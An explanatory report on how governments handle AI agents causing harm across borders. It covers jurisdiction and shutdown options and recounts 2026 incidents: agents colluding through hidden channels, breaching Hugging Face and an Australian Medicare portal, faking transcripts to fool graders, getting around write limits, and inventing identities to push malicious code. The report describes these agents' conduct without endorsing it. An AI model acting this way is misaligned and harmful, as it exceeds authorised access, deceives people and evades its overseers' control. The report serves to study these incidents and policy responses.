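# Government responses to an uncontrolled AI system causing harm across borders: enforcement, bounties and international institutions

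## What is an AI system that nobody controls, and why do borders matter?

A rogue AI system is one that acts outside what anyone responsible for it has authorised. The term implies nothing about motives or consciousness. To stop such a system, public authorities need someone who can switch it off and the legal power to make that person do it. Both are harder to get when the developer, the computers and the victims are in different countries, because a state's police and courts can normally compel people only on its own territory. Governments have had to deal with this problem in practice since 2026, when AI agents broke into the computers of outside organisations.

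An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that carries out a task over many steps without a person dictating each one. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, describes a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and plans again. Ordinary software around the model turns its output into actions and feeds the results back to it. The model is a file of numbers, called weights, that training produces. Anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model. Each running instance is a copy, and one system may have thousands.

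The developer of an AI system trains the model, the operator sets it to work, and the host owns the computers it runs on. One company may fill all three roles, or three companies in three countries may each fill one.

Definitions of loss of control vary. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), written for the research institute RAND, uses the term for situations in which "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment backed by more than 30 countries, uses a narrower definition, under which the system must be outside anyone's control and regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. A bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025 uses a much broader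 one, which covers a system that merely operates beyond its intended scope, according to *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank. An agent that exceeded its intended scope for a weekend but stopped when its developer shut it down would therefore count as a loss of control under the bill but not under the international report.

This report uses RAND's definition, which falls between the two. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University white paper, also adopts it and distinguishes this kind of case from deliberate misuse and ordinary system failure. The paper notes that both of those cases involve an owner whom a government can order to act.

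### Who could receive the order to stop

Suppose first that the system runs on computers its developer controls. It may cause harm on another continent over the internet, but all its copies are in the developer's country. The government there can order the developer to disconnect the model, revoke its permissions or shut down the hardware. Even *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of worst cases, describes this as often a practical and effective safeguard. In all the serious incidents publicly documented so far, the system ran on such computers and the developer could still switch it off.

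If the developer will not or cannot act, other parties can. Colgan and colleagues list them in order of escalation. A cloud provider can cancel credentials, a data centre operator can close the facility, internet carriers can cut its connections and, as a last resort, a utility can cut its power. The later steps are less targeted but no more certain to work, since backup generators may keep a data centre running after the grid connection is cut. In some cases the developer never had the power to shut the system down. In the paper's example, a firm licenses a model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased data centre capacity. The licence gives the developer no operational control, so an order would have to go to the firm or to the data centre.

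Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run their own copy. The developer can later stop offering the file, and platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can remove it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, removal deters many casual users, but nobody can withdraw all the copies that already exist. Nobody has a list of those copies either. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that the developer of a closed model can usually monitor its use and withdraw it, while open-weight models generally allow no central monitoring. Authorities therefore have to find and deal with the operator or host of each harmful copy separately. They also have little reason to stop the other copies, since most people who download a model do no harm with it. Theft of a closed model's weights would create much the same situation, though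 according to the international report, no confirmed public case was known as of December 2025.

The hardest case is when copies of the system obtain their own computing power, by renting servers or breaking into them, and have no responsible operator. A government can then turn only to the hosts, who may not know what is running on their machines. Before giving any orders, it would have to find the hardware, for instance by tracing an internet address. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) notes that the system might have spread to only a few data centres that are easy to locate, but warns that tracing could also prove "effectively impossible".

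Nobody has publicly documented such a case. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two studies from 2025 that reached different conclusions about how close models had come. Neither showed a system that kept replicating itself, without human help, through a realistic series of obstacles. Both studies predate current models, so they are weak evidence about what those models can do.

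### One incident in four countries

A hypothetical case shows why borders matter. A small company in Canada builds an agent that tests billing software for security flaws. It runs the agent on servers rented from a firm in Finland and pays for them from an account in Singapore. One Friday night the agent gets out of its test network and into the live billing systems of several hospitals in Brazil, where it changes passwords and locks out the staff. The company's monitoring shows a normal test run, and its employees have all gone home.

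Brazilian investigators can see the damage, collect the hospitals' logs, block the incoming traffic and open a criminal case. They can use the logs to trace the traffic to an internet address belonging to the Finnish firm, but they can't identify the customer from there, because the name is in the firm's records.

The servers are in Finland, but Finnish authorities have no reason to inspect them until someone complains. The host sees a customer who pays on time and uses a lot of computing. Once alerted, the authorities could make the host disconnect the servers or hand them over, but they would not know whether the agent also had copies elsewhere.

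An account in Singapore has a holder's name and a series of payments for servers. The authorities could freeze it to prevent the next rental, but the servers already paid for would keep running.

The people who can end the incident in minutes are in Canada, but Canada knows the least about it. Nobody there has complained, and no Canadian computer has been harmed. If Brazil's investigators knew whom to call, one call might be enough, because the system still runs on computers its developer controls. If the agent had also rented servers in a fifth country, under an account the company had never heard of, the call would stop only the copies in Finland.

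### Making law for conduct abroad and enforcing it there

Brazil may well treat the break-in as a crime under Brazilian law, although the company is Canadian and the servers are Finnish. States routinely apply their own law to conduct that begins abroad and causes harm at home. Lawyers call this prescriptive jurisdiction. Course material from Tampere University describes it as the range of matters over which a state claims authority, including which of its laws its courts may apply beyond its borders.

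Enforcement jurisdiction is a state's power to search, seize, arrest or shut down, and it normally ends at the border unless the other state consents. The classic authority is the *Lotus* case of 1927, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not use its power on another's territory unless a rule of international law permits it. How well this rule fits data is debated, but a teaching module from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) applies the same thinking to computers. It says that unauthorised access to machines in a foreign country can violate that country's sovereignty, even when the purpose is to trace or stop a cyberattack. A Brazilian police officer who broke into the Finnish server from Brasília and shut down the agent could therefore be breaching Finland's sovereignty. Even if Brazil convicted the company's directors in their absence, it could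 still have no lawful way to stop the program on its own.

Brazil therefore has to ask the other countries for help, formally through mutual legal assistance. UNODC's *Mutual legal assistance (MLA)* (2018) defines this as a process by which states help one another to serve judicial documents and gather evidence for criminal cases. An older method was the letter rogatory, a request from a court in one country to a court in another. In the example, Brazil needs the customer's name and the server logs from Finland, the account records from Singapore and a search of the company's offices in Canada, so it must make three requests under three legal systems. The Council of Europe cautions in a manual that states' procedures for helping one another are often bewildering, and that much depends on the attitude of the officials who receive the request.

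Police can also call each other directly. According to the Pacific Islands Law Officers' Network (PILON), this informal help usually comes before or alongside a formal request and is a good way to learn what material the other country holds. Cybercrime treaties add further channels between their members. But mutual legal assistance developed around evidence, which can often wait. The request that matters most to the hospitals is to switch off the agent, which keeps running in the meantime. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) argues that once a system has entrenched itself across borders, states will have to either coordinate or violate one another's sovereignty.

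### What it means to capture software

When police arrest a fugitive, they stop that person from doing more harm, know whom they have, and can bring the person before a court. Unlike a fugitive, software can be in many places at once, and halting one copy has no effect on the others. Courts already face this problem with ordinary files. *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that an order requiring one party to delete a file may leave other people's copies intact, and that copies may spread faster than a claimant can obtain and enforce an order.

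Capturing an AI system therefore has to mean three separate jobs: halting the known copies, preserving the evidence, and identifying who is answerable. These jobs can conflict. A host that shuts down a server immediately may erase its memory, which could be the best record of what the agent did and where else it went. An order to stop the system also has to cover the right thing. *The Law of Stop* cites the photo company Everalbum, which trained a face-recognition model on its users' pictures without proper consent. An order to destroy only the pictures would have left the company with the model. Similarly, an order only to stop an agent leaves its weights on the disk, where somebody could use them to start it again.

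The word "known" matters in that definition because a contained system that works against its pursuers might have left dormant copies on scattered devices, and these could restart once the emergency measures end. Gruetzemacher therefore separates containing a system from neutralising it. No public case has gone that far. When the system is on its developer's own computers, capture is fairly routine, since the developer stops the processes and keeps the logs. With a downloaded model, investigators also have to work out which model a harmful copy derives from. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists tools for tracing the origin of harmful models as something researchers need to develop.

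Capture also has little of the deterrent value of an arrest. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that deterrence requires an adversary that can perceive a threat and change its behaviour to avoid punishment, which may not be true of a highly capable system outside human control. Any deterrence from the law acts on developers, operators and hosts, which is a good reason to count finding the accountable person as part of the capture, even when the program has already stopped.

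### Grading how bad it is

Authorities in four countries will cooperate more easily if they agree on how serious the incident is. IST has proposed a scale for loss of control, modelled on public warning systems such as Britain's terrorism threat levels and the World Health Organization's pandemic phases. It is based on seven warning behaviours, including deception, resisting shutdown and acquiring accounts or computing resources without authorisation.

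| Level | What IST would expect to see |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No warning behaviour in research, testing or real use |
| 1, low | Warning behaviour only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same behaviour |
| 3, high | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern; two or more behaviours together in one system |
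| 4, severe | Widespread incidents; three or more behaviours in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | Compromised control mechanisms, corrective measures that do not work, and harm on a large scale |

The scale is awkward to apply because its lower levels mostly grade the general situation, as a terrorism threat level does, while parts of Levels 3 and 4 describe a single case. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), IST put that summer's incidents at Level 2, although it had found three of the seven behaviours together in one incident, which is a Level 4 condition. IST's wording doesn't make clear whether meeting one such condition is enough for Level 4.

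The hospital case presents the same difficulty, because it is an isolated incident, which suggests Level 2, but does measurable harm, which suggests Level 4. IST's criteria also leave out much of what the four governments would want to know first, such as how many countries the copies are in and whether anyone can still switch them off.

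## What have AI agents already done across borders?

The hospital case is invented, but parts of it have happened. In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute broke into, or tried to break into, computers whose owners had nothing to do with the agents' work. Most of these agents were in training or being tested. No human told them to target outsiders, and their operators could still shut them down.

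### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The largest incident grew out of ExploitGym, a benchmark on which OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on 7 July 2026. In each task, an agent must turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible by the intended route. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

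OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they all fetched software from the same internal store. An agent with an impossible task noticed that it could create folders there and that other agents could read the folder names, so it used a folder name to ask for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were writing to one another this way. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

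The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without attacking anything. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark and inferred that a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI's grader didn't check transcripts, so any agent could have passed by submitting the calculated flag. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool the check they expected. Some looked for clues about the grader at Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets for developers worldwide.

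On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed online. Early the next morning it obtained files from a Hugging Face server, and that afternoon another agent ran its own code on the company's machines. About 700 agents took part in the attack, and by early on 12 July they had reached private code and database records. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its cyber-misuse filters switched off.

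Hugging Face detected the attack on its own. A column in ThePrint, an Indian news site, says the company noticed more than 17,000 separate actions, and compares the agents to a burglar who kicks in the front door. On 13 July the company locked out the agents that were still active. It also contacted Modal, a cloud provider, to remove them from a customer's system they had been using as a base.

Hugging Face did all this without knowing whose agents they were. It had rejected some early requests as bot traffic because they came from an OpenAI server, but the campaign also used four outside accounts, public file-sharing sites and an open proxy, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI copied the agents' messages on 20 July, a week after the lockout, so it was probably investigating by then.

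OpenAI had already had one clear warning when agents' activity in the internal store caused an outage on 4 July. Its technical report traces messages between agents in the store back to May. After the outage, the company paused some evaluations and investigated. On 6 July it switched to a fresh copy of the store, which erased the messages. New runs began the following evening, and within about 20 hours agents were communicating through the store again.

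Both companies are based in the United States, so the biggest incident was mostly domestic. It could easily have spread abroad, since people in many countries download models and software from Hugging Face. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that forensic checks found no unauthorised file in the public models, datasets or packages on the site.

### How much the investigators could see

Most of these figures come from an investigation with a narrow scope. OpenAI set the period it covered, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed its seven questions with the investigators. The questions did not cover how badly the agents had compromised Hugging Face, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, or the breach of OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July.

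The investigators took no fee and spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts but could not query the main model or search the company's systems directly. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond the passages they mark.

Wijk and colleagues had far too much material for three people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They could not rule out that it had misled them. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained actions that agents had faked, though all the fakes the team found were small tests. The team also admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in affected some of its drafting decisions.

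The message counts are probably accurate because they come from a copy of the store. The account of the agents' goals depends much more on the AI's interpretation of the transcripts.

### A German wiki

Some weeks before the Hugging Face attack, other OpenAI agents took over DseWiki, a 25-year-old German-language programming wiki that people had edited only about twenty times in the previous decade. The agents were doing timed web research and were allowed to read the internet but not write to it. An old feature of the wiki let them write anyway, and they used it to share answers and ways around their restrictions. They left about 17,000 edits under more than 3,700 names. Simon (2026) points out in *The Crowd in the Machine* that the agents chose these names themselves, so the number of agents is unknown.

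According to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison, the agents began posting lists of links on 24 May, and a human moderator noticed the lists on 2 June and deleted them as spam. The agents made around 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. They detected that somebody was deleting their pages but kept posting until 22 June.

The moderator could see the spam but did not know who was responsible for it until early September, when a group of outside researchers called the Nightingale Collective published a reconstruction. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) reported OpenAI's confirmation on 7 September, three months after the moderator's first clean-up.

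Other people then searched for more sites. One German researcher gave the published messages to his own AI agent and had it search the web for the same odd names and phrases. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that his volunteer group traced likely activity to at least 14 websites. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) gives a lower figure, and a researcher quoted by The Express Tribune (2026) counted 18. The lists may well overlap, so the counts can't be added together. The Express Tribune article, which draws on Reuters reporting, describes the activity as closer in some respects to spam than to hacking.

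### Tests that reached real targets

Anthropic's incidents also began in security tests. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) summarises four cases that the company disclosed. In each, Claude models doing capture-the-flag exercises (practice hacking problems) had been wrongly told that they had no internet access, and they reached real systems. In one case, a model published a malicious software package that was installed on 15 computers. Anyone can download a public package, so the victims of such a release could be in any country.

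The instructions were wrong, so a model might reasonably have mistaken a real computer for part of the exercise. That error doesn't excuse cases in which a model read the evidence selectively to justify continuing, which Anthropic itself called "biased reasoning". Attribution was easy here because the company was reporting on its own tests.

In late July, AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet during tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking challenge, which AISI had set seven models on a simulated network. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not have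 to break out of the test environment to get online.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It looked up the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm, but it says that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases.

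On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. They knew immediately whose agents these were because AISI was running them. But the behaviour had started on 25 July. AISI had no system for watching the test as it ran, so the behaviour was only caught three days later, by general security monitoring.

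The case involved a British operator, American developers and an American platform, which made it more international than the attack on Hugging Face. Stopping the agents was not enough, because one had left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate, with instructions for using its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what remained.

### Following agents through public logs

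Some of the widest-ranging activity came to light through urlquery.net, a website with no connection to any AI developer. Anyone can submit a web address, and the service loads the page in its own browser and records what happens, which helps people check suspicious links. An agent that can't open a page directly can submit the address to urlquery and read the result. Many of these records are public.

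Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, went through the records for Transluce, a non-profit research lab. Their clearest early example dates from 6 March, when an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics requested the data directly, then tried a service that turns web pages into text, and finally put a small program into a web address. Thousands of requests from mid-April onwards used the same technique. Many went to sites that the agents on the German wiki also used, and the traffic collapsed on the same day as the activity on the wiki.

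Transluce sorted the records into two classes by how much they looked like the work of an agent. YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026) reports 6,467 records with "significant" evidence of agent-like activity and 31,182, more than four-fifths of the total, with only "suggestive" evidence. The classes don't measure harm or identify the agent's owner, and a record in either class may be only an attempt to look up a number. The researchers are similarly cautious about bursts of simple look-ups in November 2025, which fit the pattern but could have come from something else.

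Hacking attempts were rare. The first study found three, against the University of New Mexico's digital library, the American statistics site Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. In each case an agent tested the site for common weaknesses after failing to get data by ordinary means. Cable and colleagues link the attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute to OpenAI's agents based on shared targets, methods and timing.

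*AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, describes two more attempts, both made through a Portuguese web archive that also loads pages on request. On 17 June, agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site, including one crude attempt to get past its filters. The data they wanted matched a public benchmark question about bullying and school counsellors, and over 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai". The other attempt was against Library and Archives Canada, and the team does not confidently attribute it to OpenAI. A United Nations statistics portal also received heavy traffic, according to *Researcher links 16,000 scans of a UN statistics portal to OpenAI agents* (Riley, 2026).

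None of the five hacking attempts appears to have succeeded, judging by the public logs. YAC News's headline about agents breaking into government systems on three continents therefore goes well beyond what Transluce found. But the logs are incomplete, because urlquery also allows private scans and agents may have used other routes. *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Australia's government disclosed a case in which an OpenAI agent reached non-public information. That case probably overlaps with the attempt on the health institute, so at least one attempt seems to have succeeded without the public logs showing it.

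This kind of traffic is hard for a victim to trace. When an archive in Portugal loads a page for an agent, the American department's server receives a request from Portugal. Investigators would need the archive's help before they could start looking for the agent's operator.

### Is "rogue" the right word?

Some people object to calling these systems rogue, because they think the agents had no aims of their own and followed their developers' instructions too single-mindedly. AISI says its agents acted to complete the task they had been set, and that it had not specifically told them to avoid deceiving people. *Compositional Threat Analysis* finds no evidence that the model behind the Hugging Face attack intended harm for its own sake. Lemieux and Abouzeid prefer "deviant", because it describes a departure from rules without implying intent, as "criminal" does. They also stress that humans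 built the environment, granted the access and set the tasks.

The objection is right about motives, but an agent can pursue its assigned task by means nobody has authorised. The instructions for ExploitGym named the one flaw each agent could use. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack on Hugging Face as outside their task and unethical, and joined in anyway. That makes them rogue if the word means acting without authorisation. AISI's case is less clear because it had given its agents internet access and set few limits, though nobody there had approved fake identities or malicious code.

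The objection matters for what governments do next, because an agent working on a set task has an operator who started it and can normally stop it. Finding that operator is a better first step than hunting for the software as if no one controlled it.

### Who noticed, and who could stop them

Outsiders discovered most of these incidents. Hugging Face, a volunteer moderator and researchers reading public logs all found activity that OpenAI had not disclosed. AISI caught its own agents, but only after three days. Risky Business' security newsletter *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky hacky* asked how an ordinary customer would notice a misbehaving agent if the leading labs and AISI needed days to do so.

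Attribution was fast when investigators had the agents' records, as at AISI. Without those records, it took months and depended on the agents making little effort to hide. They reused names and phrases and put tags in their requests. Wijk and colleagues found many attempts to falsify transcripts, but in the cases they saw, the stated purpose was always to fool an automated grader rather than a person. Later agents may try harder to hide, since AISI's agent already used Tor and rewrote its own posts.

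An agent's description of itself can also be misleading. Eicher, Elasky and colleagues (2026), in *We found a Chinese fleet*, used urlquery to trace a large group of agents that ran on the Chinese company Tencent's cloud platform between 28 September and 8 October. Some of them identified themselves as Claude, probably wrongly. Police who believed this would have called an American company about agents running on a Chinese company's computers. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists another October case, a series of newspaper searches, in which neither the model nor the operator is known. Lemieux and Abouzeid caution that the record contains only what people observed and chose to disclose, so it can't show how common such behaviour is.

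No agent in these cases survived its developer's attempt to stop it. AISI's runs ended when staff terminated them. At OpenAI, a large share of the agents attacking Hugging Face, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. The investigators think something outside the agents stopped them, but do not know what. Some agents still running after the lockout found that their credentials no longer worked, and either waited or told the others.

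This is less reassuring than it sounds, because hardly anyone tried to stop an agent that was resisting. The wiki's moderator was deleting pages and had no control over the agents. When OpenAI replaced its software store in July, agents from new runs that the company had started rebuilt the message system. Transluce found similar traffic on urlquery as late as 16 September, more than a week after OpenAI had acknowledged the wiki agents. If OpenAI's agents produced that traffic too, the most likely explanation is that the company was still launching agents that behaved this way.

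## How did governments respond to the 2026 incidents?

Australia has left an unusually detailed record of how it handled one of these incidents. An OpenAI agent broke into a website with statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and nobody in the Australian government knew about it for almost three months. That delay was the难difficulty, since the agent was an internal OpenAI system and stopping it was not a problem.

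### The break-in at the Medicare portal

The agent got in between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian Eastern time. Some accounts give the date as 18 June because it was still that day in the United States. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages from the government, reports that OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, one of the sites where Cable and colleagues found traces of a hacking attempt. When that failed, it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal researchers use to look up aggregate figures.

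After the portal refused some of the agent's requests, the agent found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the site's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. A flaw like this is serious whatever the server holds, because an intruder can often use it to gain more access.

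OpenAI told Services Australia, which runs the portal, that it had found no sign that the agent had accessed patient records or passwords, deleted data or kept lasting access to the system. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reported that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" and said the agent had reached only aggregated statistics. The model was in training and lacked the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public products.

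OpenAI's agents also visited three other Australian websites, run by the health institute, a New South Wales crime statistics bureau and the Victorian health department. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* (2026) reports that Marles called these visits "entirely normal" and said the agents accessed only public information. He may be right about what they obtained, but they also tried and failed to get non-public data from the health institute, which is not normal. OpenAI's apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), refers to unauthorised access to government "websites", in the plural.

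### Where the time went

The tabled documents and press reports make it possible to follow the news from OpenAI to the prime minister.

| Date in 2026 (Australian Eastern time) | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia | 83 |
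| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 14 September | Staff begin testing whether the flaw is real | 87 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm it; the agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and office, and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |
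| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 95 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it from New York | 97 |

The Australian prime minister's office heard about the break-in after 92 days, and OpenAI accounted for 83 of them. OpenAI seems not to have known about the break-in for the first 54 days. It found it only because the Hugging Face attack in July had prompted it to review billions of earlier training and evaluation runs. If Hugging Face had not caught the agents on its servers, Australia might never have found out.

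For the next 29 days, OpenAI knew about the incident but did not tell the Australian government. The company says it wanted to finish investigating so it could give a detailed account, and admits that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, during this period, in early September, and says Altman did not mention the incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian and others.

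OpenAI eventually sent a five-paragraph message to an inbox meant for members of the public who find security flaws. Staff checked the inbox once a day, so it was poorly suited to a report that OpenAI's own system had already broken in. The company called the matter a "security vulnerability", and Services Australia handled it as one. Its staff spent the first working days confirming that the flaw existed and closing it, which is a sensible way to handle an unverified tip. But nobody seems to have treated a foreign company's AI entering a government server as urgent in itself.

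The government's own review, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), reached a similar view. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* concludes that Australia's procedures are well designed for malicious cyber activity but not for recognising "novel incidents of this kind". Officials were unsure whether this incident was new, or how new, so they did not consider the wider policy questions early. The review recommends better information sharing between the technical agencies and the National Cyber Security Coordinator, who is supposed to bring in the rest of government.

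The delay did little damage because the agent was no longer in the system. But Services Australia did not begin closing the flaw the agent had used until mid-September, and anyone else who found it before then could have used it too. The delay would have been much more dangerous if the agent had left something behind. Later agents in the British case took only days to pick up accounts that an earlier one had left on GitHub.

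The tabled messages also show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready. The company held nearly all the facts and could publish them at any time, while the government was still working out what had happened on its own server.

### The question of criminal charges

Albanese announced a taskforce and a forensic investigation with help from the Signals Directorate. The taskforce was to examine whether anyone had broken Australian law and whether that law was still adequate. According to an Associated Press report carried in Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026), the taskforce would examine whether OpenAI could be criminally charged. Several Australian AI experts called for a prosecution.

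OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the Medicare breach, according to a November Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The measures the Australian government announced that month did not include a fine for the company. When a journalist asked Prime Minister Anthony Albanese whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

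The most likely obstacle to a hacking prosecution is intent, because these offences generally require that a person meant to gain access and knew it was unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have told the agent to break into anything. Tony Burke, the minister for home affairs and cybersecurity, seemed to have this in mind when he said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

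The review's eighth recommendation asks officials to consider two ways around the problem. Parliament could add criminal penalties for the worst breaches of AI regulations, or it could create a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit that offence if it was responsible for developing a model that caused harm and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Prosecutors would have to show that the company's precautions were inadequate, but not that anyone intended the break-in. Australia already has an offence of this type for companies whose associates bribe foreign officials.

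Such an offence might not have covered the Medicare case. A court would have to decide whether reading some file names and aggregate statistics counts as harm, and ministers had called the impact minor. Albanese avoided a direct reply when asked whether the new laws would have covered the June break-in, according to Bot Mutiny.

The AI researcher Toby Walsh argues that AI companies are so rich that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough", and that the people in charge should be criminally liable. The offence described in the review is aimed at companies, so unless Parliament adds personal liability, the usual punishment would be a fine, which Walsh thinks they can absorb.

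### What Australia plans to change

OpenAI apologised in late September, and Albanese replied that the company had been "very constructive and open" since the breach became public, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry into AI in Sydney, which Altman did not attend. Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business* reported that Kwon said the company should have alerted the government sooner and promised changes, including immediate reporting of incidents. Des Viranna, a consultant quoted in the article, pointed out that OpenAI made these commitments only after a parliament had asked for them.

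On 10 November the government published the rapid review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. It initially withheld the review itself, which Albanese suggested was for national security reasons, but has since released it. Marles had said the report showed that Australia's cybersecurity protections were "really good". The published summary is less positive in its conclusions about incident procedures. Services Australia and the Signals Directorate both took part in the review, so the government was reviewing itself.

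The recommendations rely heavily on cooperation with the companies. They include exchanging staff with AI developers and continuing to encourage those firms to open research and safety offices in Australia, partly to gain leverage over them. The reasoning is that developers know far more than any government about what their models do. That was plainly true in the Medicare case, where OpenAI's review found an intrusion the Australian government had missed. But this approach also leaves the government dependent on the companies it is trying to supervise, and a country that is trying to attract AI companies may hesitate to punish them.

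On reporting, the third recommendation asks the government only to "consider" mandatory deadlines. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this creates no new duty and sets no start date. Ministers went further when they announced the recommendations. They plan a dedicated AI safety regulator that could impose "significant penalties", and they are considering six obligations for AI companies:

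- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks from their models
- notify the Australian government rapidly of incidents
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
- adapt when standards and rules change

The AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find enough people able to do this work.

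Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, tabled the emails and text messages on 23 November after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. As of early December, none of the new obligations is law. The government plans to introduce its bill in 2027, and until Parliament passes it, Australia is relying on OpenAI's promise to report sooner next time.

### Responses elsewhere

Other authorities have mostly been trying to establish what happened. In the United States, the FBI became involved in the Hugging Face case, Alabama opened an investigation, and members of Congress asked for a briefing. The EU is reportedly inquiring into the agents' takeover of the German wiki. None of these steps is a charge or a fine. Texas has sued OpenAI and Altman, but over the company's marketing of ChatGPT and children's access to it, according to Bot Mutiny.

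Britain's position was different because a government body, AISI, was running the agents and did not have to wait for a company to write to it. AISI published an account that included its own failure to monitor the test, which is a much better record on disclosure than OpenAI's in Australia. But this is weak evidence of how Britain would deal with a foreign company, since AISI was reporting on itself and is not a regulator.

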